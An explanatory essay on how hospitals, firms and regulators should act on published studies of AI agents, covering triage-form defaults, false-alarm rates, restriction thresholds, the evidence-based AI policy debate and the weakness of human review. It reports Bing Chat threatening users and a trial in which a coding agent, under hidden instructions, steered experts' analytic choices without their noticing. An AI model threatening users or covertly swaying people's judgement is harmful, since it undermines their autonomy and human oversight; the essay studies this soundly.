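Laws such as the AI Act leave most of the detail to the organisations that build and use these systems, so a hospital, bank or ministry has to decide which published results apply to its own agent, what to do about them, and how long the decision should stand.

### From a published result to a rule

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to fill in its triage form, which opens with "non-urgent" already selected. A manager there has read about the simulated grocery store in which agents kept a preselected product about 92% of the time.

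The manager should first write down the exact claim that matters to the hospital, which is that this agent classes urgent patients as non-urgent more often when "non-urgent" is already selected than when the form opens blank. The grocery result makes that claim worth testing but doesn't establish it. Jensen and colleagues attribute a tendency to a model only if it persists through changes that should not affect the answer, such as asking again or reordering the options. Their results also show why a claim should be specific to the task. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on crisis escalation, but none did on whether a state should build nuclear weapons.

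The next step is to list what differs between the tested model and the deployed system.

| | Grocery experiment | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Six models, at several reasoning settings | One model, at the setting the hospital pays for |
| Instructions | Choose between two products | Follow the hospital's triage guidelines |
| Tools | A shop's web page | The form, patient records and laboratory results |
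| Users | No real customers | Patients who may be frightened or vague |
| Review | Nobody checks the choice | A nurse can change the category |

Any of these differences could strengthen the effect or remove it, and it is hard to predict which by intuition. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Cherep and colleagues give an example from an older branch of AI, where switching between two seemingly equivalent versions of a task changed which learning method performed best.

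The hospital then tests its own system. It could take 200 past cases that doctors agree were urgent and have the agent complete the form twice for each, once with "non-urgent" preselected and once with the field blank. Suppose the agent wrongly enters "non-urgent" for 24 patients with the preselected form and 10 with the blank one, including eight patients it misclassifies both times. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 11. Cherep and colleagues note that engineers harden computer networks by studying what happens when communication fails, and the hospital should likewise test what its agent does when the laboratory system is down.

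Now that the danger is confirmed, the hospital should choose the mildest measure that deals with it, which is to make the form open blank. This takes almost no effort and keeps the agent in use, and the hospital could reasonably have done it before running the test. The change would not help the 10 patients whom the agent misclassified on the blank form, so their cases need a separate investigation.

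Finally, the rule needs an expiry date. The hospital might accept the test for twelve months, or until somebody changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its reasoning setting, whichever comes first. A date is necessary because a provider may alter a model's behaviour without changing its name, as Vaccaro points out. Between full tests, the hospital could rerun a stored set of urgent cases. Comparing two runs of 400 cases would detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% about three times in four.

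The rule should also specify what happens on the expiry date, because otherwise the old decision continues. If a permission lapses, the hospital must retest the agent before using it again. If a restriction lapses, the regulator must either justify it with new evidence or allow the product again.

### How often a warning is right

Most organisations can't test everything themselves, so they must sometimes act on other people's studies. How far they should trust a warning depends on what share of suspected dangers are real and how often studies are wrong.

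Suppose researchers investigate 1,000 suspected dangers, of which 300 are real, and their studies detect 80% of the real ones. Careful studies wrongly flag 5% of the 700 that are not real. Fragile studies wrongly flag 40%, which is also the chance of at least one false positive when a researcher runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and reports whichever one comes out positive.

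| | Careful studies | Fragile studies |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers detected | 240 | 240 |
| False alarms | 35 | 280 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 87% | 46% |
| Real dangers missed | 60 | 60 |
| Correct all-clears | 665 | 420 |
| Chance of danger despite a negative result | 8% | 12.5% |

The 87% is 240 ÷ (240 + 35), and the 46% is 240 ÷ (240 + 280). Both kinds of study detect 240 real dangers, but more than half of the fragile studies' warnings are wrong. Searching for an effect would also turn up more of the real dangers, but even if fragile studies detected all 300, their positive results would be right only 52% of the time.

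The assumption that 30% of suspected dangers are real matters a great deal. If only 10% were real, a positive result would be right 64% of the time in careful studies and 18% of the time in fragile ones. A striking but implausible finding therefore needs better evidence than one that fits what people already know about the system.

### When a restriction pays

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless restriction, and H the harm that a justified restriction prevents, after subtracting what the restriction itself costs. Restricting the system brings an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when

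p > C / (C + H).

If C equals H, the threshold is 50%. A positive result from a careful study (87%) justifies a restriction, but one from a fragile study (46%) does not. If H is four times C, the threshold falls to 20% and both results justify a restriction, though acting on fragile studies still leads to 280 needless restrictions instead of 35.

When the harm from a needless restriction (C) equals the harm from a missed danger (H), acting on every fragile warning is worse than ignoring the studies altogether. It leads to 280 needless restrictions and 60 missed dangers, which together do as much harm as 340 needless restrictions. Ignoring all the studies would do as much harm as 300.

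When the potential harm is greater still, the decision depends on how far a negative result can be trusted. If H is ten times C, the threshold is about 9%. The probability of danger is 8% after a negative result from a careful study, so the system can go ahead, but 12.5% after one from a fragile study, so the restriction should stay. A ministry considering an AI tool for nuclear crises is in this position, and should examine the quality of the tests the tool passed more closely than that of the tests it failed.

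Nobody knows H and C exactly, but a range is often enough. If a hospital thinks that H is between three and six times C, the threshold lies between 14% and 25%, and a 46% chance of danger is above that whole range. If the probability falls within the range of thresholds, another test may be worth the delay. Suppose a second team follows up a fragile positive result with a careful study that uses its own wordings. A second positive would raise the probability of danger from 46% to 93%, and a negative would lower it to 15%. Either result would settle the decision, whether H is equal to C or four times as large. These figures hold only if the second study doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

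### Choosing how strict to be

Most measures fall somewhere between restricting a system and doing nothing, so a choice between only those two is too crude. In the next example, the hospital suspects that its agent underrates some emergencies, and an uncorrected danger would cause 100 units of harm. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost if the danger is not real | Harm prevented if it is | Best choice when the probability of danger is |
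|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 9% |
| Monitor what happens to patients | 2 | 20 | 9% to 29% |
| Have a nurse confirm each "non-urgent" decision | 25 | 75 | 29% to 83% |
| Withdraw the agent | 150 | 100 | Above 83% |

Each threshold compares a measure with the next milder one. Moving from the nurse's check to withdrawal adds 125 units to the harm from a false alarm and prevents 25 more units of harm when the alarm is correct, so withdrawal is better only above 125 ÷ (125 + 25), or 83%. A hospital that compared withdrawal only with doing nothing would set the threshold at 150 ÷ 250, or 60%, and might withdraw an agent when a nurse's check would have been better.

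With these figures, a positive result justifies withdrawal if the study was careful and the nurse's check if it was fragile. Monitoring is still needed after a negative result from a fragile study.

Few organisations will have such figures, but the same reasoning suggests which kinds of evidence can support which measures.

| Evidence | Measures it can usually support |
|---|---|
| One model and one wording, with no test of the deployed system | Further testing, and repairs that cost almost nothing |
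| The same effect across several wordings and models in realistic conditions | Monitoring, warnings to users, and extra checks on the affected cases |
| The effect in the deployed system, confirmed by people outside the original team | Limits on use, such as excluding the affected patients until a repair passes a new test |
| Severe harm that persists after repairs and that no milder measure controls | Prohibition of that use |

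The main exception is harm that nobody can reverse. Monitoring helps only if staff can notice early failures and correct them, so it offers little protection against a mistaken nuclear launch. A government can forbid AI systems to launch nuclear weapons without waiting for an experiment, because the potential harm is so large and the benefit so doubtful. The same argument doesn't justify banning a model that summarises intelligence reports, because a ban would give up more benefit and analysts can check the summary against the originals.

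### What a wrong rule costs

A false alarm deprives people of the system's benefits. If a regulator withdrew health chatbots because of the headline that they miss half of all emergencies, some users would call a doctor instead, but others would search the web or wait. The harm therefore depends on what people use instead. For example, an employer who abandons a screening agent over a small bias may return to recruiters with a larger one.

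False reassurance is harder to notice because people tend to stop looking after a test finds no problem. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986 after nine successful launches, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Cherep and colleagues make a similar point about animal research, where failures to detect an ability were often due to the testing method. A report that an agent "showed no bias" should therefore state how large a bias the test could have missed.

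A rule can also respond to a real problem but address the wrong cause. The first version of the triage replication attributed the problem to the requirement to answer with a letter, so a developer who acted on it might have replaced the letters with free text. The closer replication suggests that this change would have made the advice slightly less accurate. The developer might also have stopped looking for the reason the agent underrated asthma. Before requiring a safeguard, a regulator should have someone test the system with and without it.

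Some deployment rules stay in force after the model they were written for is replaced. GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points in one hiring audit, while a later Llama model favoured Black names by 3.0. If an employer exactly offset the GPT-3.5 bias and kept that correction after switching to the Llama model, the gap in favour of Black names would grow to about 5.1 points. A rule that sets a maximum gap and requires a new audit for each model would avoid this problem, because it applies whichever group the model favours.

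The harm from lost trust comes later. Suppose an agency has acted on many fragile warnings, sees that more than half were wrong, and decides to act on only half of the next batch. It would ignore 120 of the 240 real dangers that the studies detect. If H is four times C, this does as much harm as 480 needless restrictions. The agency would also avoid 140 false alarms, but that offsets less than a third of the harm. Researchers can limit this damage by saying at the outset how uncertain a warning is, and by announcing a failed replication as prominently as the original result.

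### How much evidence to demand

The threshold formula requires an estimate of the probability of danger. Much of the political argument is about what governments should do when nobody can make that estimate, and who should have to collect the missing evidence.

In a 2024 article supporting evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy" (as quoted by Casper and colleagues). An overlapping group returned to this argument in *Science* in 2025. The 2024 article also called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what exists without it. For example, an agent whose decisions differ by 2 percentage points between two groups may still be an improvement on human recruiters whose decisions differ by 3.

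This caution is well founded because laws are slow to change, and a ban prevents people from gathering the evidence from ordinary use that might show the ban to be mistaken. The position also does not require waiting for a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling and simulation as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. On this view, experiments with AI participants can inform policy if they are good enough.

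Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to obtain. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A model that has learned not to make openly prejudiced statements may still associate groups with different traits, which is harder to detect. Policymakers who rely only on existing evidence will neglect such harms.

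Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for more research to postpone regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had helped British American Tobacco play down the risks of smoking, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties that the article did not list. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. Readers should know about these ties, but the ties do not refute the article's argument.

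Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to introduce process rules, because these produce knowledge. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular reports on how systems behave after release. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union required regular post-release reports.

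This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. In the formula, C is small for a duty to report and large for a ban, so the same weak evidence can justify the duty but not the ban. The 2024 article itself supports incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in either.

Process rules still create work. Casper and colleagues call the burden of misdirected paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks to society. This comparison is more convincing for a handful of large developers than for a small clinic that must document every change to a prompt. In response to the objection that the burden is excessive, they say large developers have already promised to do much of this work. They also address the fear that reporting will lead to stricter laws, arguing that it would do so only by persuading lawmakers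 with evidence.

A greater weakness is that a duty to assess risks can produce a lot of fragile evidence. If results vary between versions as much as they did in Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, a company could meet a loosely worded duty by reporting whichever version suited it. The duty should therefore specify the model version, require several wordings, and make the company report every variant it tried.

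Waiting for evidence is easier to defend when the evidence is easy to gather and someone must produce it by a fixed date. A hospital can test a triage agent on old cases in a few weeks. If the developer must supply the results before release, the delay costs the developer money. But when the product is already in use and nobody has to test it, patients bear the risk until the debate ends.

### Whether human review works as a safeguard

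Many proposed rules allow an agent to give advice as long as a person makes the final decision. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They say current agents leave users to catch mistakes while giving them almost no means of doing so, and that long reliance on automation weakens the skills reviewers need.

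*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic, tested how much an agent influences experts when more than one answer is reasonable. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative to recommend whether to extend an advisory service to all the farms or discontinue it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, built on Claude Opus 4.8.

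The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes them, the analysts chose

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service;
- whether to weight farms equally or by production.

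For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). The agent's preference was assigned at random, so the analysts' own views cannot explain this gap. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

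The evidence is weaker for the final recommendation, where the agent's preference produced a shift of 17 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion mainly through the choices that lead up to it. KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. That weakens the registration, but flexible analysis is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points.

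The analysts' accounts would not have revealed the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A regulator would therefore learn little about an agent's influence from signed statements of independent judgement.

Both options were always defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and the 86% figure does not show how often experts accept an agent's mistakes. An analyst with no strong view had little reason to resist, and the cooperative was imaginary, so a careless choice harmed nobody. The agent also seems to have improved the technical quality of the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done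 with it. Banning such agents because of the 86% figure could therefore do more harm than good.

Another experiment does measure how well people catch mistakes. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people checked AI answers for errors of fact, bias and unsafe actions. Their overall accuracy was 62.5% when they worked alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% with assistance, depending on which of two AI assistants they used. Assistance improved their judgements where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, they caught only 20.6% of the errors, compared with 36.7% on their own.

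If the nurses in the invented hospital caught errors at the assisted rate, their check would prevent about 21 units of harm, not 75. That is hardly more than monitoring prevents, and the check costs more than twelve times as much. Trained nurses may do much better than the people in this study, but the hospital should find out whether they do before counting their check as a safeguard.

Expertise seems to help in some tasks and not in others. In the Anthropic trial, according to IT之家, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. But in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), where 20 professionals did the same data-science test with an agent, the experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work. As a result, they finished less of the test, while people who delegated more finished more but were more likely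 to submit invalid solutions. The difference between the tasks may explain this, because an expert can recognise an invalid solution, but expertise gives less protection when both options are defensible.

Review can also fail for many organisations at once. Suppose ten hospitals each ask an analyst the same borderline question, and all ten analysts use a model that leans the same way. If each analyst has an 86% chance of following that lean, there is about an 85% chance that at least eight will follow it. If they tossed coins instead, the chance of at least eight giving that answer would be about 5%. A health ministry could mistake this agreement for ten independent opinions.

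According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents could either present the best arguments for both options or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough, since people in the trial often abandoned a position they had already taken. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. These ideas are easy to try but need separate testing.

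The timing of the review also matters. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering it along the way. A reviewer who sees only the finished report on the farming cooperative would probably find it sound, because every choice in it was defensible. To notice the agent's influence, the reviewer would have to see the options as each choice was made, or rerun the analysis with the alternatives.

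A hospital can measure whether review by its own nurses adds protection. In simulated cases, it could randomly vary which of two acceptable categories the agent recommends and measure how much the nurses' decisions shift with the recommendation. It could also plant clear errors and count how many the nurses correct. If they caught 45 of 50, their true detection rate would plausibly lie between 79% and 96%. The exercise should use the hospital's normal workload and time limits, because nurses may catch errors with ten minutes per case that they would miss with thirty seconds.
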